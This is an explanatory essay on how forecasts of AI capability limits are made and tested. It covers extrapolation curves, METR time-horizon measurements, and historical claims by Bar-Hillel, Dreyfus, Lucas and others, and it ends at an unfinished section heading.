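# Linear extrapolation and plateau assumptions in forecasts of AI capability limits

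## What a forecast of AI limits claims

A forecast of AI limits is a claim that AI will be unable to do something, either by a given date or ever. Computer scientists, philosophers and journalists have made such forecasts since the 1950s, while others have promised human-level machines within a few years. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) drew on a database of 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a timeline for human-level AI. The experts' dates varied widely, and Armstrong and Sotala could not distinguish them from non-experts' dates.

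Many forecasts of AI limits rest on an assumption about the path of progress. Linear extrapolation is the assumption that AI will gain as much in each coming year as it gained in the last one. A plateau assumption is that growth will soon stop or nearly stop. Either can be right, but some claims are much easier to prove wrong than others, so it helps to establish what the forecaster has claimed before judging the forecast.

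### Never, not before 2040, levelling off

Armstrong and Sotala define a prediction as anything that constrains what people expect of the future. By that definition, "nobody will build a perpetual motion machine" is a prediction even though it gives no date. Forecasts of AI limits come in three forms: an absolute claim ("machines will never do this"), a dated claim ("not before 2040") and a claim about the shape of progress ("progress will level off").

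Ten years of bad translations fit the claim that no machine will ever translate poetry well, but they fit "not yet" equally well, and so would fifty years. Only a machine that translates poetry well could settle the matter, by refuting the claim. The survival of an absolute claim is therefore weak evidence for it. The support has to come from an argument, as conservation of energy supports the claim that perpetual motion is impossible. A few absolute claims could survive even a machine's success. Armstrong and Sotala discuss the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room argument, which holds that a program lacks the consciousness that humans have. On some versions of the argument, a machine that behaved exactly like a person would not refute it. Such a claim may be true, but it puts no limit on what machines will do.

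A forecast that AI will not reach some capability before 2040 can be tested if people agree on what counts as success. It is wrong if a machine succeeds by the end of 2039 and right if none does. The inventor Ray Kurzweil's prediction that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029 is close to checkable as it stands. In that test, a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's prediction of an "Omega point" around 2040 can't be checked until somebody works out what would count as one.

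A dated forecast is even more useful if it gives a number and a range of uncertainty. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who has since joined the AI evaluation group METR, forecast the length of software task that the best AI systems would complete about half the time at the end of that year, measured by the hours a human expert would need. The median guess was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of less than about 15 and a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) already thought these figures were much too low. Even if the forecaster's judgement is sound, a result above 40 hours should occur one time in five, so a single such miss proves little, but a string of misses in the same direction would show a bias.

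A claim about the shape of progress, such as "progress will level off", is nearly as hard to refute as "never", because even after a decade of steep growth its holder can say the levelling will come later. Specifying when progress will level off, or at what height, makes the claim testable. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's measurements and found that its inflection point, where the curve stops steepening and begins to flatten, had already passed on 6 June 2025. They offer the curve as a plausible alternative to continued exponential growth and say they are not making a rigorous forecast, but critics can still check the date.

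### Four curves

Forecasters usually project a quantity using one of four shapes. In the formulas below, $y_0$ is the latest observed value of the quantity, and $y(t)$ is its value $t$ periods later.

| Shape | Formula | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| No change | $y(t) = y_0$ | the quantity stays where it is |
| Straight line | $y(t) = y_0 + a\,t$ | the same gain, $a$, in every period |
| Exponential | $y(t) = y_0 \cdot 2^{t/T}$ | the same factor in every period, with a doubling time of $T$ |
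| S-curve (logistic) | $y(t) = \dfrac{K}{1 + e^{-r(t - t_0)}}$ | near-exponential growth that slows and approaches a ceiling, $K$ |

In the S-curve, $r$ sets how steep the climb is and $t_0$ is the inflection point, where the curve begins to flatten. At $t_0$ the exponent is zero and the formula gives $K/2$, exactly half the ceiling. So if the inflection point fell in June 2025, the ceiling is twice the curve's level in that month, and later measurements that keep landing well above that ceiling refute the fit. Long before $t_0$, the 1 in the denominator hardly matters and the formula is close to an exponential, which is why a ceiling cannot be detected from early data.

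Suppose a quantity has gone from 1 to 2 to 4. A straight-line forecast keeps adding 2, the most recent gain, while an exponential forecast keeps doubling. An S-curve forecast with a ceiling of 5 is fitted through the last two observations and levels off toward that ceiling.

| Periods ahead | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Straight line | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 |
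| Exponential | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
| S-curve, ceiling 5 | 4 | 4.8 | 4.97 | 4.994 | 4.999 | 4.9998 |

The forecasts range from 4 to 8 one period ahead, a spread that a little measurement noise could hide, and from 4 to 128 five periods ahead. Doubling fits the three observations exactly, while the S-curve with a ceiling of 5 gives 0.5 at the first observation, where the true value was 1. That mismatch is evidence only against a ceiling that low, because an S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000 matches all three observations to within about a thousandth and gives roughly 115 five periods ahead.

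These curves look different again on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal factors. The step from 1 to 2 takes up as much room as the step from 64 to 128. Here are the same forecasts as heights on such a scale, counted in doublings from 1:

| Periods ahead | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Straight line | 2 | 2.6 | 3 | 3.3 | 3.6 | 3.8 |
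| Exponential | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| S-curve, ceiling 5 | 2 | 2.26 | 2.31 | 2.32 | 2.32 | 2.32 |

On an ordinary chart tall enough to show 128, the exponential rises steeply and the other three curves are compressed near the bottom. On the logarithmic chart, the exponential is a straight line. The curve with steady gains of 2 flattens, which makes progress seem to be running out even though the absolute gains haven't shrunk. The S-curve flattens from the start, so its inflection point is visible only on the ordinary chart.

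The term "linear extrapolation" causes some confusion. METR (2026) uses it to describe its projection of AI progress, which is a straight line on a logarithmic chart. This means that the number of hours doubles repeatedly. An ordinary linear extrapolation adds the same number of hours each year, which gives a very different forecast.

### What the curves measure

A curve of AI progress usually plots scores on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks on which researchers test AI systems. Most benchmark scores are percentages, which cannot exceed 100, so the curve must eventually flatten however fast the systems improve. A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so high that it can no longer distinguish between them. A flat curve near the top therefore shows that the benchmark can no longer measure progress, which may or may not have stopped.

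Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) wanted a measure without that cap because individual benchmarks were saturating faster and faster, and none could place GPT-2, from 2019, on the same scale as the models of 2025. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, they proposed the time horizon, which METR has maintained since. A system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which it succeeds a stated share of the time, usually 50% or 80%.

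To find it, they assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest take a person seconds (pick out the shell script from four file names). One of the hard ones, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies by writing custom code for a graphics chip, takes eight hours. Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks against the clock, and the geometric mean of the successful times became the length of the task; for 21 tasks the researchers had to estimate. Each AI system then tried each task about eight times. Longer tasks turned out to be harder for the systems too, and Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve to that decline:

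$$p = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the system completes the task, $t$ is the time the task takes a human, and $h$ is the system's 50% time horizon. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. When $t$ equals $h$, the bracket is zero and $p$ is one half, which is why $h$ is called the 50% horizon. The slope $\beta$ sets how quickly $p$ falls as tasks get longer.

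When the slope is 1, the formula simplifies to $p = h/(h+t)$. A system with that slope and a two-hour horizon has a 50% chance of completing a two-hour task, an 80% chance for a half-hour task and a 20% chance for an eight-hour task. Its 80% horizon is therefore 30 minutes, a quarter of its 50% horizon. For other slopes, a METR note on the statistics gives the 80% horizon as $h \cdot (1/4)^{1/\beta}$. Kwa and colleagues found that real systems had 80% horizons four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

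The function $\sigma$ is the S-curve again, with a ceiling of 1. Here it varies with task length for one system at one moment, so its shape has no bearing on whether $h$ levels off over the years.

A time horizon measures tasks by how long they take a person, not by how long the AI runs. A two-hour horizon describes tasks that take a person two hours. The AI is typically several times faster on the tasks it gets right, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the group publishes its measurements. Leaving a system running overnight doesn't lengthen its horizon, and neither does having it complete many short tasks. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems still count as one-hour tasks, because many people could divide them up.

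A 50% time horizon describes average success across tasks of a given length, so a model's odds on individual tasks can differ. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR found that it always solved about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Task lengths are based on the time needed by someone skilled but new to the project. When Kwa and colleagues timed real fixes to METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. The kind of task matters even more. METR puts horizons for visual computer use, such as clicking through a graphical interface, 40 to 100 times lower than those for software work.

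The horizon has no upper limit in principle, but the set of tasks used to measure it does, and by early 2026 that set was close to saturation. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released that February, with a 95% confidence interval that Cotra gives as 5.3 to 66 hours. Too few tasks were long enough that the model failed them, so the data could hardly distinguish a one-day horizon from a two-day one. METR now labels estimates above 16 hours unreliable. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that measurement was getting harder while the capabilities kept improving. The growth rate is better established than any single estimate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the uncertainty in the human times and found that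 the doubling time changed by less than 10%.

### Choosing a curve

None of the four shapes is wrong in itself, but a forecaster should give a reason for choosing one. Forecasting no change is sensible for next week, for example. The straight line and the exponential can describe the same facts, because when a time horizon doubles at a steady pace, its logarithm rises linearly. That leaves open which scale better reflects difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI systems than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

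The most common reason for choosing a curve is that it fits past data. METR compared three curves on models released between early 2019 and March 2025, and an exponential matched the models' time horizons far better than either a straight line or a hyperbola, which steepens faster than any exponential. This is good evidence about those six years, but it applies to later years only if whatever produced the growth continues. A curve with enough adjustable parameters will also fit almost any past data. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, therefore used a harder test. It fitted several candidate curves to part of the data and checked which best predicted the rest. On three of its four measures of capability, the results strongly favoured a recent acceleration over a single steady trend.

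A forecaster can also argue from the causes of growth. Ge and colleagues argue that data alone cannot rule out either continued exponential growth or a coming plateau, so they add a model of where the growth came from. In their model, AI capability is the product of two technologies, the underlying language model and the later training that teaches it to reason step by step. Each follows its own S-curve, and the second began rising quickly as the first was flattening, so the combination looked exponential for years. If that account is right, growth continues only as long as new technologies of comparable importance keep arriving. Forecasters would then disagree mainly about how likely the next breakthrough is, and to estimate that they need evidence about research as well as the record of past horizons.

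## Arguments that machines will never do something

Someone who thinks that machines will never be original won't be swayed by how fast benchmark scores are rising, because on that view more of the same progress won't help. But they still need a reason for the claim. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the paper that proposed the Turing test, the mathematician Alan Turing collected several early examples of such claims and observed that most were made without supporting reasons.

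Turing described critics who would grant everything that machines had done so far but say that nobody would ever make one do X, where X might be having a sense of humour, telling right from wrong, making mistakes, falling in love, enjoying strawberries and cream, or learning from experience. "No support is usually offered for these statements," Turing wrote, and he suggested that they came from induction, or generalising from cases. A person sees thousands of machines in a lifetime, all of them ugly, limited to one narrow job and useless for a slightly different one, and concludes that machines have to be like that. Turing compared this to the way most English children decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French.

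The machines people had seen by 1950 were too narrow a sample to show what machines in general could do, because they could store very little. Even a thousand digits of storage had been very rare until shortly before, and Turing thought that small stores explained many of the supposed limits. For instance, he wrote that the complaint that a machine's behaviour has little variety was "just a way of saying that it cannot have much storage capacity".

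Ada Lovelace made the most famous claim of this kind in 1842, when she wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished, "has no pretensions to originate anything". Turing agreed that Lovelace had seen no evidence that the Engine could originate anything, but it doesn't follow that it couldn't. The Engine was a universal machine, so with enough storage and speed, and the right program, it could imitate any other digital computer. If any digital computer can ever be original, the Engine could have been too. Universality also makes absolute claims about computers much broader than they sound, because a claim about what "a computer" can't do covers every program that anyone will ever write.

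### The box in the pen

In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960), the philosopher and logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would enable a computer to work out what "pen" means in a very short story. Little John is looking for his toy box, and at last he finds it. "The box was in the pen." John is very happy. Anyone with good English understands at once that the pen is a playpen. Bar-Hillel knew the field well. He had organised the first international conference on machine translation and, by his own account, was probably the only person working on the subject full-time in June 1952.

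Bar-Hillel's reason was that readers know how big things are. A toy box fits in a playpen but not in a writing pen, and no dictionary contains that fact. He didn't think more text would help either. Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum had started much of the machine translation research, had argued that seeing enough of the words around an ambiguous word will settle its meaning. Bar-Hillel replied that this is true only for intelligent readers, who also use what they already know.

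Colleagues kept suggesting simply giving the machine the knowledge. Bar-Hillel called this "utterly chimerical", since the machine would need a universal encyclopedia and the facts people know are in a sense infinite. Anyone who knows that a room contains exactly eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. People infer such facts when they need them, and nobody in 1960 had a serious proposal for making a machine do the same. Macklovitch (1995) pointed out that the example requires both knowledge of sizes and the ability to reason with it.

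Bar-Hillel was inconsistent about how much this proved. He began by calling fully automatic high-quality translation a dream that would not come true "in the foreseeable future", which was correct. By the end, he claimed that a few percent of the work lay "beyond the reach of every conceivable effort". He based both claims on the same evidence, that nobody could yet see how to do it.

The methods that eventually worked learned how words are used from large amounts of text, so nobody had to write an encyclopedia. Centrone, Perini Brogi and Reifberger (2024), in *Machine Translation*, illustrate the change with a similar puzzle, "He saw her duck", followed by a sentence about a woman's fear of being hit by a football. A system of hand-written grammar rules processes one sentence at a time and may well take "duck" to mean the bird. A statistical system, which has counted how words occur together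 in a large collection of translated books, rates the verb as more likely near "football". Language models take this approach much further, learning from vast quantities of text.

Farrell (2024), in *You, human*, used three systems to translate Bar-Hillel's story into Italian. OpenAI's GPT-4 translated "pen" as *penna*, the writing tool, while Google Translate and DeepL used *recinto*, an enclosure such as a sheep pen. Farrell, a professional translator, still sides with Bar-Hillel, arguing that these systems follow patterns in the neighbouring words and have no concept of size. That may be true, but Bar-Hillel claimed that no program could pick the right sense, and two of the three picked an enclosure. The sentence is also a poor test, because people have discussed it in print for over sixty years and the systems may have been trained on it.

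Every year, the machine translation conference WMT has annotators score machine translations alongside human ones. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, reviewed part of this record and found that the human translation ranked first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, and in none of three in 2024. For 2025, Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, reported that human translations were in the top group for only six of 15 pairs. The organisers used the human translations they could get, which set a lower standard than the best translators would. Kim and colleagues found marked errors in 19% to 87% of the human-translated segments, depending on the language pair. The 2025 systems also still had trouble with specialised terms, unusual input and grammatical gender. Even so, machines have met Bar-Hillel's standard of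 "a quality comparable to that of a qualified human translator" on many of these texts.

Bar-Hillel had been even more pessimistic about literature. In *Can Translation Be Mechanized?* (1954), he wrote that a novel's translator needs imagination and some creative ability, and Time's *Translation Trouble* reported that he had given up all hope of a machine producing an acceptable translation of a real work of literature. At WMT in 2025, literary texts were the easiest category. This is weaker evidence against his view than it seems, because the organisers deliberately picked hard documents for news, speech and social media but had too little literary material to do the same there, and their English "literature" was two chapters of an amateur story from a fan-fiction site.

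Bar-Hillel was right that good translation takes knowledge of the world. His conclusion has held up less well because he wrongly assumed that a machine could have such knowledge only if people wrote it all down and supplied rules for using it. What he called "imaginable" was limited to what specialists could imagine in 1960.

### What chess was supposed to require

Another kind of argument holds that computers will stop improving because they lack something that people have. The classic example is *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a paper that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote for the RAND Corporation. Dreyfus started with the field's unmet predictions. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, had predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In October 1960 the program that Simon wrote with Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw lost in 35 moves to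 a ten-year-old novice, and in 1965 no program could play even amateur chess.

Dreyfus thought Simon's chess forecast had a more basic problem than an overly optimistic date. Chess positions branch so quickly that no program can follow every line of play, so it must discard most of them, and every rule for discarding them either threw away good moves or left too many to examine. People seem to avoid this problem. Dreyfus quoted a player thinking aloud, who noticed that an opposing rook was undefended and only then started to calculate. Newell, Shaw and Simon had themselves estimated that a person considers fewer than 100 positions per move, so Dreyfus thought the player could not have found the rook by checking the pieces one by one. He called the first step "zeroing in" and attributed it to "fringe consciousness", a marginal awareness of the whole board. He called the calculation that followed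 "counting out" and thought it was all a computer could do.

Dreyfus also argued that a chess program needs a definition of danger. Whether a piece is in danger depends on what defends it, who has the initiative and whether a forced mate is coming, and at some point those things depend in turn on which pieces are in danger. A person makes the idea as precise as the move requires. A program, he argued, must either use a crude definition and play badly or use a complete one that is circular.

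From this Dreyfus concluded that "the boundary" of what digital computers could do was "near". He thought they could handle rote association and simple formal tasks such as noughts and crosses, but that chess and Go would yield "to only a small extent". He called translation, riddles and the recognition of distorted patterns "totally intractable". Real progress on these, he argued, would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort", of which the only existing example was the human brain.

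Two years later Dreyfus lost to Mac Hack, a program by Richard Greenblatt, as *The chess game “Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack Ⅵ” (1967) annotated* (2017) recounts. According to *MacHack Attack*, Dreyfus had asserted that no program could beat even a ten-year-old, but the ten-year-old in the 1965 paper is a novice who had already beaten a chess program. Dreyfus called himself a rank amateur, so his loss didn't refute the claim that computers would master chess only to a small extent. IBM's Deep Blue refuted it in May 1997 by beating the world champion, Garry Kasparov, thirty years after Simon's deadline.

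Deep Blue won largely by searching through possible moves, examining about 200 million positions a second. Dreyfus may well have been right about how people play chess, but he wrongly assumed that a program would have to play the same way to play well.

Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, made a related mistake in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) when he guessed that no program built only for chess would ever beat everyone. He thought a program that could do so would have general intelligence, and might turn down a game because it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. Deep Blue could only play chess. Here both the conclusion and the reason for it were wrong, since world-class chess didn't require general intelligence.

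Dreyfus's predictions were better than the chess story suggests. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, compared his 1965 paper with the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop. The Dartmouth organisers were leading experts with a sensible research plan, and they expected a significant advance on language, abstraction or self-improving machines from one summer's work. Dreyfus had no background in computing, yet he foresaw that the optimism of 1965 would fade and that ambiguity in language would be a severe obstacle. Armstrong and colleagues judge that he was often right for the right reasons, though they fault him for taking his predictions to extremes. John McCarthy, one of the Dartmouth organisers, conceded in *Reply to Dreyfus's* (1986) that the critics' history of the field was "approximately correct".

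Dreyfus was also right that the methods of his day would not be enough. He quoted the mathematician Claude Shannon, who wondered about a computer that would work naturally with patterns and vague similarities instead of step-by-step arithmetic. This roughly describes a neural network, the kind of program behind today's translation systems. But neural networks run on ordinary digital computers, so the field needed different programs rather than a different kind of machine, as Turing's point about universality would suggest.

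### Too many moves to search

In July 1997, two months after Deep Blue's victory, the *New York Times* quoted the astrophysicist Piet Hut as saying it might be a hundred years before a computer beat people at Go, and maybe longer. His forecast included a timescale, but the reason behind it, that the game has too many possibilities, would equally support the claim that a computer would never win.

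If a player has about $b$ moves to choose from at each turn and a game lasts about $d$ turns, there are roughly $b^d$ ways for the game to go. The usual round figures are 35 moves and 80 turns for chess, and 250 moves and 150 turns for Go:

$$35^{80} \approx 10^{123}, \qquad 250^{150} \approx 10^{360}$$

Faster computers barely help a Go program that examines every continuation, because looking one move further ahead takes 250 times as much computing. If computing power doubles every two years, a 250-fold gain takes about 16 years, so a century of progress adds about six moves. Programs can safely skip some continuations, which reduces the computing needed, but each further move still multiplies it. Go is also harder to score partway through a game than chess. A chess program can get a rough idea of who is winning by adding up the pieces, whereas all Go stones are alike. On those assumptions,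 a hundred years was a reasonable guess.

In March 2016, about 19 years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world, by four games to one. The number of possible games had not changed, but AlphaGo searched only a tiny fraction of them. DeepMind had trained one neural network to suggest promising moves, which guided the search, and another to estimate who was winning. In an earlier match against the European champion, Fan Hui, AlphaGo evaluated thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had against Kasparov.

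Dreyfus had recommended something very similar in 1965. His table of activities listed chess and Go as requiring global intuition combined with detailed counting out, and he thought a player who did the zeroing in personally and left the counting to a machine would be formidable. In AlphaGo, the first network did the zeroing in that Dreyfus had assigned to the human player.

The size of a search space limits only programs that have to search most of it. Human players were evidence in 1997 that Go could be played well without such a search. A better argument for a long wait would have been that nobody knew how to give a program a strong player's judgement or when someone would find out.

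### What the theorems rule out

Some statements of the form "no machine will ever do this" are theorems. Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can decide, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. If such a program, $H$, existed, a programmer could write another program, $D$, that takes the text of any program $p$ and runs $H$ to check whether $p$ stops when its input is its own text. $D$ then runs forever if $H$ outputs "yes" and stops if $H$ outputs "no". When $D$ is given its own text, $H$'s output about $D$ is wrong in either case, so $H$ can't exist.

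This proof applies to every future AI, but it rules out only a program that is right in every case. A machine could still give correct answers for nearly all the programs that people actually write. Armstrong and colleagues make the same point about a result that Bruce Edmonds used to show that no intelligence can outperform all others in every circumstance. That result still allows a machine to outperform every human in every situation that a human will ever meet.

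The best-known attempt to get more out of a theorem uses the work of the logician Kurt Gödel. Take a formal system $F$, meaning a fixed set of axioms and rules whose proofs a computer can check, and suppose that it is strong enough for arithmetic. In 1931 Gödel showed how to construct a sentence $G$ that is true exactly when $F$ has no proof of it:

$$G \leftrightarrow \text{“}F \text{ has no proof of } G\text{”}$$

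If $F$ is consistent, meaning that it never proves a contradiction, then it cannot prove $G$, so $G$ is true. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961) that this separates people from machines. He reasoned that any machine that proves theorems corresponds to some formal system, and that the machine can't prove that system's Gödel sentence, but a person can see that the sentence is true. The physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), and concluded that the brain must use physics that no computer can simulate.

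The usual reply is that the person has proved less than it seems. What a person can see is that $G$ is true if $F$ is consistent, and $F$ can prove that much itself:

$$F \vdash \mathrm{Con}(F) \rightarrow G$$

Here $\mathrm{Con}(F)$ is the statement that $F$ is consistent, and $\vdash$ means "proves". To go further, the person has to know that $F$ is consistent. Mathematicians have good grounds for thinking that a short list of familiar axioms is consistent, but nobody could check a system complicated enough to match everything a human mathematician can do. In 1960 the philosopher Hilary Putnam gave this reply to an earlier version of the argument.

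Turing had already made two further objections in 1950. The first was that nobody has proved that the human intellect is free of such limits, and people give wrong answers too often to be very pleased when a machine does. The second was that a person who outwits one machine has not outwitted every machine. A second machine can take the consistency of $F$ as an additional axiom and easily prove $G$, although it will then have a Gödel sentence of its own.

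Armstrong and colleagues traced the dispute over Lucas's argument to the assumption that an actual computer program behaves like a perfect logician, who believes everything that follows from the axioms and nothing else. People manage well enough with contradictory beliefs, and so can a program that guesses, makes mistakes and corrects them. Lucas's argument may still hold for an idealised theorem-prover, but it needs an extra step to apply to any machine that somebody might build.

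The argument has little content as a forecast. Armstrong and colleagues note that Lucas's conclusion places no limit on how well machines perform, and the most they can draw from it is a prediction that self-reference will cause trouble for advanced AI. For the same reason, the proofs of famous open problems that AI systems produced in 2026 don't refute Lucas. Any theorem provable from ordinary axioms was always within a machine's reach in principle, because a program that lists all possible proofs in order of length will eventually find a proof of it, though the search might take impractically long. The systems that found the 2026 proofs efficiently are as subject to Gödel's theorem as any others. Their proofs do refute a looser claim, often defended by appeal to Gödel, that machines can't do original mathematics.

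### Moving the goalposts

Other absolute claims are about what goes on inside a machine. Turing quoted a 1949 lecture by the brain surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who would not agree that a machine equals a brain until it could write a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt". A good sonnet alone would not meet that condition. Performance doesn't settle Searle's Chinese Room argument either, so a machine's success at chess does not refute such claims. Armstrong and colleagues do extract a testable prediction from Searle's supporting remarks, that AI would not succeed by attaching labels such as "red" and "block" to symbols and shuffling the symbols by rule, and they count it as correct.

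A problem arises when a claim about what machines can do becomes a claim about inner life after a machine has done it. AI researchers have long complained that critics make this kind of switch, saying that a task requires intelligence until a computer can do it and then calling it mere calculation. In his 1979 book, Hofstadter repeats the computer scientist Larry Tesler's joke that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet. Turing noticed the habit before AI had any notable successes. He wrote that critics are not much impressed when someone explains how a machine could do one of the things they say it can't, because the method is bound to be mechanical and they think it "really rather base".

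Critics can fairly reply that people proposed chess as a test because they thought it was a sign of broader ability, and Deep Blue showed that it was a bad sign. In 1996, after the machine had won its first game against Kasparov, Hofstadter told the *New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it didn't. He was changing the test, but he also admitted that he had been wrong about chess and explained why. This reply is weaker against a single language model that translates, writes software and proves theorems, because such a model has the breadth that Deep Blue lacked.

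One way to tell revision from evasion is to check whether the critic named a test in advance, as Dreyfus did. Paul Armer, a colleague at RAND, had asked for a clearly defined task that only people could do, to serve as a milestone. Dreyfus offered the activities he considered intractable, including translation, and added that machines capable of them "could not be digital computers". His claim has failed that test, at least if one judges by results alone, a qualification Centrone and colleagues also make. Dreyfus later denied having said that AI was impossible. Armstrong and colleagues dismiss the denial because the 1965 paper strongly suggests that progress had a limit. The book that grew out of that paper, *What Computers Can't Do*, reappeared in 1992 as *What Computers Still Can't Do*.

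Optimists can be just as flexible about what counts as progress. Dreyfus complained that two AI researchers defined it as any movement toward the ultimate goal. By that definition, he wrote, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress toward reaching the moon.

### How common the claims are

A list of sceptics' famous failures doesn't show how often sceptics are wrong, because people retell the failures and forget the correct predictions. In 1960 the computer scientist Herbert Gelernter wrote that hardly any expert would dispute that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory three years later. Anyone who did dispute it was right, but has been forgotten. In 1957 another researcher expected that within about two years a device would be able to read a whole printed page at a glance, but in 1963 no versatile print reader was in sight. Sceptics of such forecasts were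 right as long as they denied only that machines would succeed within a few years.

The share of experts who answer "never" in surveys depends heavily on the question. In 2006 Dartmouth College held a conference, AI@50, for the fiftieth anniversary of the original workshop. In a poll there, 41% of respondents said it would take more than 50 years for machines to be able to simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said "never".

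In 2012 and 2013, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked experts when machines would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Each expert gave the dates by which the chance of success would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and could answer "never" for any of them. Of the 170 who replied, two chose "never" for the 10% date, seven (4%) for the 50% date and 28 (16%) for the 90% date. Those 28 did not necessarily think that such machines are impossible, because an expert who sees an 80% chance of success, however long people keep trying, would also answer "never" for the 90% date.

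Wording probably explains some of the gap between the two polls, but not all of it, because they reached different people and only 31% of those Müller and Bostrom invited took part. Müller and Bostrom asked about doing jobs, while the other poll asked about "every other aspect of human intelligence", which could include consciousness. A person might reasonably expect a machine to do every job in the economy and still answer "never" to the other poll's question.

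## Inferring limits from the failures of current systems

Many forecasts of what AI will never do start from an experiment. Someone asks a system an easy question, gets an absurd answer and concludes that no system of that kind will ever get it right. Spelled out, the reasoning has four steps:

1. Researchers test a system.
2. The system makes errors.
3. The researchers attribute the errors to something that all systems of that kind share, such as learning only from text.
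4. They conclude that later systems of that kind will make the same errors.

The weak point is the diagnosis in step 3. People rarely dispute that the errors happened, but a wrong answer can have many causes. The model may be too small, the question may be ambiguous, or the researchers may have asked it badly. In 2021 a team introduced Delphi, a model trained on people's ethical judgements, and reported that it scored about 91% on their test while OpenAI's GPT-3 scored about 52%, close to chance. When the team reworded the prompt and added a few worked examples, GPT-3 scored about 84%.

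A critic can support the diagnosis by testing models of several sizes and generations, since errors that become less common as models grow were probably due to size. A stronger test is to find the cause, remove it and see whether the errors stop. A critic who trusts the diagnosis can also predict what the next model will get wrong, and how often, before anyone has seen it.

### Old failures, new systems

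Researchers often cite the failures of older systems without checking whether newer ones share them. Bowman (2022), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, collected cases in which specialists in language processing made current systems look less capable than they were. In 2017, Robin Jia and Percy Liang showed that a simple algorithm could alter the passages in a reading test so that people still answered correctly but the best systems often didn't. The best system they tried scored 81 on the original test and 39 on the harder of two altered versions. By 2019, a newer system, XLNet, scored 69 on that harder version. Papers still cited the 2017 result as a fact about neural networks in general. One award-winning paper from 2020 used it to support a statement about "current deep learning systems".

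Delays in research make it harder to infer the limits of AI from the failures of current systems. Bowman randomly sampled ten papers analysing language models from a 2021 conference. None of them examined a model released after summer 2019, and five examined only BERT, which Google had released in 2018. On one test of common sense, BERT scored slightly below chance, while DeBERTa, a newer model that could have been studied with much the same methods, scored 96%. Anyone who reviewed such papers would be comparing the successes of new systems with the weaknesses of old ones.

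Some test sets contain only questions that a particular model got wrong. That model scores zero by construction, and similar models will also score badly, however capable they are. Bowman points out that someone could build such a test against a careful human, because people disagree about many of these questions.

Several papers also misused a theoretical argument by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning. These papers cited it as a prediction of how well such a system will translate or answer questions, but it doesn't cover performance on those tasks. Bowman considers the argument sound if meaning is the relation between language and the world outside it.

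Bowman proposed that anyone reporting a failure should specify what kind of model failed, whether it was much weaker than the best available, and whether the test was designed to trick it. The proposal covers only failures because developers deliberately carry successes over to the next model, but not failures.

Bowman presented this understatement as an overreaction to hype. When Bowman shared a draft online, one reader replied that academics understate existing methods in many fields, including fields without hype, because doing so makes their own method look better and their work seem necessary, and because many of them copy citations without checking. A paper that cites the 2017 failures and then announces a fix is probably not trying to dampen enthusiasm. Bowman largely agreed. If the reader was right, the bias will remain even when the hype fades, and forecasters should always check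 which model a reported failure came from.

### Marcus's lists

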